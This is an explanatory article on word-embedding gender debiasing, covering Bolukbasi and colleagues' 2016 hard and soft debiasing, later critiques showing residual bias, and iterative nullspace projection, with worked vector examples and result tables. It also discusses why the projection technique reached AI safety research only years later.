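# Word-embedding debiasing as early concept erasure, and its late use in AI safety

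## Vectors, directions and the two research communities

Word-embedding debiasing edits the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words in a language-processing system to remove a social bias, usually about gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), subtracting a "gender direction" from the vectors for words such as "nurse". This was an early case of concept erasure, which means editing vectors so that nobody can recover a chosen property from them, while changing little else. Around 2023, AI safety researchers began applying the same operation to large language models. Some built on the earlier work, and others did not cite it.

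### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called its vector. A program learns the table from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues edited came from Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word. Researchers commonly scale every vector to length one and measure how similar two words are by the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The inner product then ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values for more similar words.

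In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) noticed that each relationship between words had a characteristic offset, meaning the difference between the words' vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". Using simple arithmetic with these offsets, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions.

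It is not obvious why subtracting one word from another should mean anything. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation that starts by treating each word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes: feminine or not, royal or not, noun or adjective. Suppose that each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting any given neighbouring word by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. "King" and "queen" then differ by a single factor, the same one that separates "man" from "woman". For any neighbouring word x,

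P(x | king) / P(x | queen) = P(x | man) / P(x | woman).

Successful embedding methods work with the logarithms of such co-occurrence rates. Logarithms turn multiplied factors into added terms, so each attribute adds a fixed term to a word's vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" cancels every term except the one for gender.

The same account explains the odd earlier finding that the analogies persist even after researchers remove pairings such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman" from the text. The pattern comes from how each word relates to the rest of the vocabulary, so deleting a few pairings hardly changes it. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, had already derived conditions for the arithmetic to work, also from co-occurrence statistics.

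The equation holds only roughly in real text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used embedding, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. Paired words also differ in ways other than gender. For example, "man" is also an exclamation, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb meaning to exempt from a new rule. The differences "woman" minus "man" and "she" minus "he" are therefore not quite parallel, so anyone who wants a single gender direction has to estimate it, preferably from several pairs. A direction here means a vector of length one along which some property varies.

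### Hidden states and probes

A word embedding gives "bank" the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. A neural language model computes a new vector for each piece of text at each of its layers, and this vector, called the hidden state or activation, depends on the surrounding words. In a transformer, the design behind current chat assistants, the hidden state starts as an embedding of the input, and each layer adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a survey of how researchers study the internals of models for safety purposes. Because the hidden state is built up by addition, it is at least reasonable to look for directions there too.

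The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden states. If a concept has such a direction, adding it to a hidden state should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the inner product of a hidden state with the direction should measure how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The studies catalogued by Lee and colleagues support this view. Some found directions for gender, sentiment and refusal, but in one the days of the week form a circle. The catalogue also shows that a label like "gender" can cover different things. One team tested whether a direction turns "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about a nurse, and a direction that succeeds at the first task may not succeed at the second.

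To find out what vectors encode, researchers train a linear classifier on them, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A classifier used to inspect a network is called a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two papers from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. By 2016 the technique had spread to hidden states. Another group had applied it to a translation system, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had used it to compare the layers of a network, finding that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

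Both successful and failed probes can mislead. A successful probe shows that information is available in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. A failed probe may only mean that the researcher tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to detect black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which might have suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Probes trained to detect "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

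### Projecting out a direction

The operation at the centre of this history takes one line. For a vector v and a direction g of length one,

v′ = v − (v·g)g.

Because g has length 1, the inner product v·g measures how far v extends along g, and (v·g)g is the part of v that lies along g. Projecting out g means subtracting this part, which leaves v′ = v − (v·g)g. The result has no component along g, because v′·g = v·g − (v·g)(g·g) = 0.

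Three-number vectors are enough to see it work. Let

- he = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- she = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- nurse = (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64)

In a three-dimensional example, "he" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "she" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "nurse" is (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64), all of length one. The difference "he" minus "she" is (1.2, 0, 0), which scales to the direction g = (1, 0, 0). Before any edit, the dot product of "nurse" with "he" is 0.6 × (−0.48) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192, and with "she" it is 0.768. The component of "nurse" along g is −0.48. Subtracting −0.48 times g leaves (0, 0.6, 0.64), which has length about 0.877, and dividing by that length gives roughly (0, 0.684, 0.730). The edited "nurse" has a dot product of about 0.547 with both pronouns, so it meets Bolukbasi and colleagues' goal that a gender-neutral word should be equally distant from "he" and "she".

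Adding a direction is a different operation, although the two are easy to confuse because both involve g and a plus or minus sign. Addition computes v + ag, with the same number a for every vector. With a = 0.96, "nurse" becomes (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) and leans towards "he" as much as it leaned towards "she" before.

| Edit to "nurse" | Score with "he" | Score with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.768 |
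| Project out g, then rescale | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Add 0.96g | 0.768 | 0.192 |

The difference between addition and projection is clearer with a second word, engineer = (0.48, 0.6, −0.64), which leans male. Adding 0.48g happens to bring "nurse" to zero along g, as projection does, but it moves "engineer" to 0.96. The gap between the two words along g is unchanged, so a linear classifier that told them apart by their first number needs only a new threshold. Anyone who knows what was added can subtract it. Projection removes each vector's own component along g, so both words end at zero and the gap disappears. The original vector cannot be recovered from the edited one alone. Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs, while concept erasure in its simplest form uses projection.

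Even projection may leave information about gender stereotypes in the vectors. After projection and rescaling, "nurse" becomes (0, 0.684, 0.730) and "engineer" becomes (0, 0.684, −0.730). Each scores 0.547 with both "he" and "she", so neither word shows bias by that test. But their third numbers still differ in sign. If the same holds across the vocabulary, with positive third numbers for the jobs that text associates with women and negative ones for the jobs it associates with men, a classifier can ignore the first number and still sort the jobs by gender stereotype as accurately as before.

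Bolukbasi and colleagues called this difficulty indirect bias. They asked the reader to imagine deleting every gendered word from an embedding, leaving none to compare with "receptionist". "Receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football". Removing the information is a much stronger condition than equalising the scores. The linear version requires that no linear classifier predict the property from the edited vectors better than a predictor that does not use them.

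### Fairness research and alignment research

Fairness research studies bias and discrimination in machine-learning systems, including systems that process language. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) describes a typical concern of the field, which is that an algorithm used to help decide who gets credit, insurance, medical care or parole will build an existing bias into those decisions. FAccT and a sister conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES) both date from 2018 and are the field's main dedicated conferences, though much of the work on bias in language appears at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. FAccT's programme chairs (2026) counted a record 985 full submissions for that year's meeting. FAccT's 2027 call for papers includes value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" but excludes papers on "purely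 hypothetical concerns", a phrase that quite a few alignment researchers would suspect refers to their work.

Alignment research, often called AI safety, aims to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend and stay under human control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace it to philosophical arguments about human extinction, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into a technical agenda in 2016, the year of the debiasing paper. The agenda's five problems included systems that exploit flaws in their reward and the supervision of systems too complex to check in full, but not bias in word vectors.

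Alignment researchers also publish differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they supplemented a collection of reviewed papers with preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An earlier collection by Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, held 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and 707 papers from a preprint server. Publishing this way is fast, but there is no referee to point out that a method was already published in 2016. The founders of a planned alignment journal concede in *an alignment journal features and policies* that feedback on such work is very uneven, and that expert review often reaches only the most popular pieces. Conference referees also miss prior work, so this can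 be at most part of an explanation.

Both labels are rough. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and classed 51% of those with two or more papers as mixed, even though most co-authorship in their data stays within one camp. That figure probably overstates how many people belong to both fields, since a single paper with keywords from both lists is enough to class an author as mixed. But the people in this history are hard to sort into camps. The 2016 debiasing team worked at Boston University and Microsoft Research, and published before FAccT existed. The researchers who found the "king" and "queen" arithmetic were studying language, not discrimination or runaway AI. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the 2016 paper on probes and is a senior adviser on the 2026 safety survey by Barez and colleagues. Yanai Elazar, another author of that survey, helped invent iterative nullspace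 projection, the more thorough erasure method of 2020.

The method of projecting out a direction fits on one line and was public in 2016, with a worked application and a memorable title, but it became common in alignment research only from about 2023. That delay still needs explaining. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" also spread late. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These counts cover all of machine learning, and people can project out a direction without using the phrase. Still, the counts suggest that people who study large models were not yet in the habit of thinking in directions when the debiasing paper appeared.

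Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when research groups work in separate compartments, tools from one can be "rediscovered" in another without citation. The seven-year gap may mean that alignment researchers overlooked the earlier work. Alternatively, they may have had little use for the operation until language models were good enough to be worth editing, or until someone had shown that it worked on hidden states as well as on word lists.

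## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings, 2016

### Schmidt's experiment with teacher reviews

The idea of projecting gender out of a word embedding is slightly older than the 2016 debiasing paper. In *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), Ben Schmidt, a historian then at Northeastern University, trained an embedding with 500 numbers per word on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors. Schmidt then removed two directions from every word's vector, first "he" minus "she" and then "man" minus "woman", and called the operation vector rejection.

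Before the edit, the twenty words nearest to "she" included "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, "he" was the closest other word, and "guy" had risen from 1,826th to about sixth. "Professor" had also replaced "teacher" on the list. Schmidt attributes this to students using the grander title more often for men. Schmidt also looked for words that became each other's closest match after the edit. These included "uncle" and "aunt", as one would hope, but also "genius" and "goddess", and "surgeon" and "nurse".

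Schmidt was looking for those pairs because he wanted to learn how students write about men and women, "not to change the world, in various ways, but to understand it". Stripping gender from "mother" and "king" along with everything else did no harm for that purpose, though it would be a drawback in working software. The removal was also slightly incomplete, because "he" minus "she" and "man" minus "woman" are not perpendicular, so subtracting the second direction puts back a little of the first. On the linguistics blog Language Log, *Bookworm on vector space models* (2015) recommended the post within days.

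Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with independently identifying the bias and removing gender dimensions, in an approach they call "similar but simpler". They wanted an embedding that engineers could use, so they had to decide which words should keep their gender. They also estimated a single direction from several word pairs, wrote formulas for bias, and asked people whether the edited embedding was less stereotyped.

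### Ten pairs and one direction

The ten pairs were she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. To check that the pairs captured what people mean by gender, the team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to suggest words that are male or female by definition, such as "menswear", and words that are linked to a gender only by stereotype, such as "sewing". The team then guessed each word's gender from whichever member of a pair was closer to it. With she–he, the guesses were correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. With Mary–John, they were correct for only 75% of the definitional words.

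The next step combines the pairs. Subtracting a pair's average from each of its two words leaves half the difference between them, once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these leftovers vary most. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten differences, the first principal component is the vector g of length one that maximises

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)².

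Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single principal component explained most of the variance in the gender pairs, and they took it as the gender direction. Any ten vectors have a first principal component, so they checked how far this one stood out by repeating the calculation on 1,000 sets of ten random vectors. In those sets, each component explained only slightly less variance than the one before. Their method allows for a subspace of several directions, but they used one.

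Bolukbasi et al. (2016) did not test whether a straight direction can represent gender bias well. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) did so in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* by building nonlinear versions of the method, which can follow curved patterns. These performed no better than the original on any of their benchmarks, and one version was often worse. They point out that some other nonlinear method might still do better. But the straight-line assumption looks reasonable, and the weaknesses of the 2016 method mostly have other causes.

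### Neutralise, equalise or soften

The main version of the algorithm, hard debiasing, has two editing steps. The first, "neutralize", projects g out of every gender-neutral word's vector and rescales the result, as in the earlier example with "nurse". This step was enough in that example because "he" and "she" differed only along g. Real pairs also differ in other directions, so "babysit" might still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" after this step.

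"Equalize" deals with this by editing the gendered pair. Let μ be the average of the two words and ν what remains of μ after projecting out g. Write w_g and μ_g for the parts of w and μ that lie along g. Each word w in the pair becomes

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖.

Both words now share everything except their component along g, where they are equal and opposite. For example, take g = (1, 0, 0) again, with

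- grandmother = (−0.48, 0.36, 0.80)
- grandfather = (0.48, 0.80, 0.36)
- babysit, already neutralised = (0, 0.60, 0.80)

Before equalising, "babysit" scores 0.856 with "grandmother" and 0.768 with "grandfather". Here ν is (0, 0.58, 0.58), so equalising changes the two words' vectors to (−0.572, 0.58, 0.58) and (0.572, 0.58, 0.58), and "babysit" then scores 0.812 with both.

Without subtracting μ_g, "male" and "female" would have ended up with identical vectors, because both lie on the female side of the gender direction. The team speculated that phrases like "male nurse" might explain why both words fall on that side.

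Equalising also destroys some useful distinctions. A language model should find "to grandfather a regulation" likelier than "to grandmother a regulation", and identical vectors outside g make that harder. The softer variant therefore looks for a compromise. It applies one linear transformation T to the whole embedding, choosing T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖².

The columns of W are all the word vectors, and those of N are the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes to the inner products between words, and the second penalises leaving neutral words aligned with gender. λ sets the balance between the two, and when it is very large, T removes the gender component of neutral words entirely, as neutralising does. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and found soft debiasing less effective against stereotypes than hard debiasing.

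Soft debiasing grew out of a June 2016 workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues. The team used only the he–she direction and trained the transformation on 350 stereotyped words. On 88 other stereotyped words, the variance along he–she fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while for random background words it barely changed. This is good evidence that the transformation carries over to new words, but weaker evidence that it reduces stereotypes, because the team measured success along the same direction they had trained the transformation to suppress.

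### Which words keep their gender

Hard debiasing does not remove gender from words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", because an embedding that lost this information would be worse at representing English. Far fewer words are gendered than neutral, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered ones and treated all others as neutral.

The team started from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and collected words whose definitions contained terms such as "female", "man" or "sister". They then checked the candidates by hand. They removed "mating", for example, because its definition mentions a female but the word applies to both sexes. With web search in mind as the application, they classed doubtful words as neutral. This left 218 gender-specific words. Most are what one would expect, but the list also includes "lion", "deer", "feminism" and "handyman". The team acknowledge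 that the choice is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

The 218 listed words came from a cleaned vocabulary of 26,377 words, while the full Google News embedding has 3 million. To cover the rest, the team trained a linear classifier to tell the listed words from the others and ran it on the remaining vocabulary, which brought the total to 6,449. The classifier was over 99% accurate, but labeling every word neutral would also be over 99% accurate, since the list makes up less than 1% of the cleaned vocabulary. The classifier's F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that belong on the list with the share of listed words that it flags, was about 0.63. That implies quite a few mistakes of at least one kind. A stereotyped word that the classifier wrongly flags keeps its stereotype. The main experiments avoid this problem by using the cleaned vocabulary and the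 hand-checked list.

### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is a link between a neutral word and gender itself, such as "nurse" lying closer to "she" than to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as the average size of the neutral words' components along g:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ.

Here N is the set of neutral words, and the cosine is the inner product, since every vector has length one. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula is a plain average. With c = 0, any word with a nonzero component along g counts in full, which might suit settings such as college admissions, where even a small preference is unacceptable. The direct bias of 327 occupation words was 0.08 with c = 1.

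To measure indirect bias, such as the link between "receptionist" and "softball", write w⊥ for what remains of w after projecting out g. The share of the similarity between w and v that gender accounts for is

β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥)/(‖w⊥‖‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v).

If two words had a similarity of 0.30, and projecting out g and rescaling reduced it to 0.10, β would be 0.20/0.30, or 67%. The team found the same share for these two words.

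They came to this pair by ranking occupations along the line from "football" to "softball". The five nearest the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Gender accounted for −1% of the link between "pitcher" and "softball", which makes sense because softball has pitchers, but 35% for "waitress". At the football end, gender accounted for 2% of the link between "footballer" and "football" but 31% for "businessman".

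These percentages depend on the assumption that g contains all of gender and nothing else. If part of the stereotype lies in other directions, β does not measure it. The two formulas also cannot show whether hard debiasing worked. Once the neutral words have no component along g, direct bias is zero by definition, and so is β for every neutral pair, however close "receptionist" still is to "softball".

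### What the tests measured

The main test was on analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the embedding for pairs of words x and y that relate to each other as "she" does to "he", scoring each pair by

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y),

provided that x and y were no more than a distance of 1 apart, and zero otherwise. The limit on distance keeps the two words reasonably close in meaning. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

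In the original embedding, most of the ten workers saw a stereotype in 29 of the 150 pairs (19%), including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, the number fell to 9 (6%), while appropriate pairs such as queen–king remained.

Debiasing does improve the analogies generated from the embedding, but the algebra guarantees most of the improvement. Equalising makes "she" minus "he" point exactly along g, and neutralising removes the g component from neutral words. Any pair of neutral words therefore scores exactly zero, so sewing–carpentry cannot make the list even if the two words remain stereotyped in every other respect. Only pairs with at least one word that was not neutralised can score above zero. All nine stereotyped pairs still on the list contain such a word, for example hostess–bartender, maid–housekeeper and salesperson–salesman. So does elephant–lion, a new pair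 on the list that no worker judged either appropriate or stereotyped.

Analogies are also weak evidence of how biased the original embedding was. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, note that standard analogy programs are barred from returning any of the words in the question, so "doctor" cannot be the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" When they lifted this restriction, the standard formula did return "doctor", and for the analogy in the 2016 paper's title it returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". The title analogy came from this standard formula, not the 2016 paper's own. "Computer programmer" is not among the 50,000 most frequent terms from which the 2016 team drew their cleaned vocabulary.

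The paper's own formula is less prone to cherry-picking, because it generates both words of a pair. But Nissim and colleagues found that its answer to the "doctor" question could be "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist", depending on the vocabulary size and the distance limit. The restriction also makes one of the 2016 successes less impressive. After debiasing, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", but the program was not allowed to return "doctor", and "physician" is about the closest alternative.

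Nissim and colleagues still say explicitly that embeddings encode human biases. The ranking of occupations from "she" to "he" is better evidence of this bias. It had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped each job was, and of 0.81 with the same ranking in a second embedding that a different algorithm had produced from different text.

The team also needed to show that they had not damaged the embedding. On two tests that compare word similarities with human ratings, hard debiasing moved the scores from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. A typical occupation word has a component of only about 0.08 along g, so removing it and rescaling gives a vector with a similarity of 0.997 to the old one. An edit that small could hardly ruin the benchmark scores, but it might also leave most of a word's stereotyped neighbours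 where they were.

Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that they had no ground truth for indirect bias, and they offer only an example. After debiasing, they again ranked occupations between "football" and "softball", a check that does not use the gender direction g. At the softball end, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" in the top five, and "bookkeeper" fell from second to fourth. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of sports, and the same pair they had used to illustrate the problem.

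Vargas and Cotterell later ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Google News embedding after projecting the gender direction out of every word. WEAT measures whether one set of words, such as career words, is closer to male names than another set, such as family words, with zero meaning no difference. The score for the bias linking science to men and the arts to women fell from 1.16 to 0.29, which was no longer statistically significant. The score for the bias linking careers to men and family to women fell only from 1.62 to 1.33. This remaining bias is consistent with the 2019 finding by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg that bias survives debiasing.

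### From word lists to applications

The 2016 paper's abstract ends by claiming that applications can use the new embeddings "without amplifying gender bias", but the experiments did not include an application. The closest example was a hypothetical search engine choosing between the web pages of two computer science students, identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the original embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine would rank John's page higher.

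Bolukbasi and colleagues also consider the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so one should debias society instead. They reply that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that less biased embeddings could "in a small way" reduce bias in society. At the very least, they argue, machine learning should not amplify it. They recommend erring on the side of neutrality, even though some users might want to keep the gender associations as useful statistics. They released their code and a debiased version of the Google News embedding on GitHub.

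The reply is sensible, but it holds only if a system built on the edited vectors is in fact less biased. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi tested this in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019); Bolukbasi was also first author of the 2016 paper. They trained neural networks to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies, using GloVe word vectors. They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between women and men in how often the network correctly recognises, say, a nurse as a nurse, averaged over 28 occupations. They also trained a separate classifier to predict the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

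| Input to the network | Accuracy on occupations | True-positive-rate gap | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Original vectors, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Hard debiasing with no words spared | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap about 30% larger. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the method's exemption for gendered words such as "he" and "she", which makes sense in a dictionary but works against debiasing in a classifier. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small gender components add noise that partly masks the pronouns. Neutralising these words removes that noise and makes the pronouns' gender signal clearer.

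Removing g from every word and equalising reduced the gap to 0.069 with almost no loss of accuracy. Schmidt had done nearly the same in 2015, but without the equalise step. That step was essential, because without it the gap was 0.103, still worse than leaving the vectors alone. Prost and colleagues suspect that projection by itself leaves too much difference between words like "he" and "she". They tested one dataset and one kind of network, so the exact figures may not carry over, but their result is still a counterexample to the general claim in the 2016 abstract.

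Developers cannot reliably tell from an embedding's bias score how a finished system will behave. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with bias in applications across several tasks and languages, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. Part of the reason was that the two measurements used different words. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched the words, the correlation became moderate to high for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or no correlation for hate-speech detection. The pronoun systems still had a bias of about 0.1 in F-score when the embedding's WEAT score was zero.

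## Iterative nullspace projection, 2020

### What hard debiasing left behind

Three years after the debiasing paper, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested how much gender information survived in the edited vectors. It also tested gender-neutral GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, where users could delete it.

Gonen and Goldberg labelled each word male or female by its component along "he" minus "she" before debiasing, leaving out words gendered by definition. They tried to recover these labels from the debiased vectors. In one test, they took the 1,000 most gendered words, half of them male, and ran k-means, which groups vectors by distance alone. In another, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. For each profession, they also counted how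 many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the profession's original lean.

| Test | Original vectors | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Professions: correlation of lean with neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

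Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows, so both methods left most of the information in place. This is unsurprising for hard debiasing, because a typical occupation word has only a small component along g to remove. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays next to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it. They worry less about analogies than about classifiers. A résumé classifier, for example, could learn to prefer men from some stereotyped words and then generalise to other stereotyped words, without ever using "he" or "she".

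Some of the recovered labels reflect meaning rather than stereotype. The most female-leaning words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which a useful embedding should keep close together. This objection applies less to the test on professions, where the correlation was still 0.606.

Projection does come with a mathematical guarantee, though a narrow one. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved it for GloVe and similar methods. Training these embeddings amounts to finding a word vector and a context vector for every word, such that their inner products reproduce a table M of co-occurrence statistics. A word w counts as unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two are equal. If each context vector is just the word vector times a constant λ, then

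M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ w·(man − woman).

Projecting "man" minus "woman" out of w makes the right-hand side zero. The edited vector then corresponds to a text in which w is equally associated with both words.

The proof assumes that the embedding reproduces M exactly, that the difference of every pair on the list is removed, and that the vectors keep their natural lengths. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead removed one direction that summarised ten pairs, and they rescaled the vectors.

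More importantly, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. Removing "man" minus "woman" guarantees nothing for "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender, but it is probably only part of the reason. Even a list of every gendered pair in English would only equalise a word's links to gendered words. In the earlier three-number example, "nurse" and "engineer" ended up equally close to "he" and "she", but could still be told apart by their third numbers.

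### Train, project, repeat

A more thorough method would have to find the remaining directions without a list of word pairs. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed training classifiers to find them. Gonen and Goldberg were both co-authors.

Researchers already used classifiers to hide attributes through adversarial training, in which one network learns a task while a second tries to predict the attribute from the first network's hidden states. These networks are hard to train, and Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that a newly trained classifier could often recover an attribute that seemed hidden. Adversarial training also needs a task, which makes it awkward for editing a finished embedding. Iterative nullspace projection learns from data in a similar way but edits the embedding by projection.

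Ravfogel and colleagues call their goal guarding. A set of vectors is guarded for an attribute against a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class can predict the attribute from the vectors more accurately than always guessing the most common value. The vectors are linearly guarded if this holds for all linear classifiers. For example, if two genders are equally common, no linear classifier can predict gender from linearly guarded vectors with more than 50% accuracy.

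The procedure for a two-valued attribute has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and scale its weights to a vector w of length one.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (x·w)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and project out its weights too.
4. Continue until new classifiers do no better than guessing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

The nullspace in the method's name is the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero. Step 2 moves every vector into that set, so the old classifier gives them all the same score. If the attribute has more than two values, the classifier has several weight vectors, and each round removes all of their directions.

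A second round can be necessary even when the first classifier is as good as training can make it. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give a construction that shows why, and a four-word version is easy to check by hand. Suppose each word leans female (s = 1) or male (s = −1) and is formal (n = 1) or informal (n = −1). The embedding stores s + n as its first number and n as its second.

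| Word | Original vector | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Female, formal | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Female, informal | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Male, formal | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Male, informal | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

Subtracting the second number from the first gives s, so a linear classifier with weights (1, −1) recovers gender perfectly. Projecting out that direction leaves both numbers equal to (s + 2n)/2, which still depends on s. The vectors are not yet linearly guarded, because a new classifier that labels a word female when its first number exceeds 1 gets three of the four words right.

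A second round projects out (1, 1) and leaves every word at (0, 0), which removes formality along with gender. In an embedding with 300 numbers per word, one more round loses far less information, though the losses add up over many rounds.

The team prove several useful properties of the procedure. Under fairly mild conditions, each new w is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a later projection cannot put back anything that an earlier one removed, as happened slightly in Schmidt's two-step version. After n rounds, the whole edit is a single matrix,

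P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ,

which anyone can apply to new vectors. They also bound the damage. One round changes the distance between two words by at most the difference between their components along w. Two words that lean equally male therefore stay exactly as far apart as they were.

### Tests on word vectors

For the main test, Ravfogel and colleagues took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words and selected 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. They used the "he" minus "she" direction only to label the words, so the classifiers could use any direction that predicted the labels. They held back 30% of the words for testing and ran 35 rounds.

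Before the edit, a linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards it scored 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. The team expected this because the method is designed to guard only against linear classifiers, but the gender information was still there for any system able to use it.

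In a footnote, they add that a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the kind of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, scored at chance. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, got 94.4% from the same kind of classifier, using the 2020 paper's training and test data. The higher score is more informative, because a classifier that succeeds proves that the information is present, while one that fails may just have poor settings.

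Iskander and colleagues offer a nonlinear version of the procedure, which trains small neural networks and moves the vectors onto each network's decision boundary. It cut the RBF classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, but the edit is no longer a single matrix. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the 2016 and 2020 methods as early linear erasure and proposes another nonlinear method.

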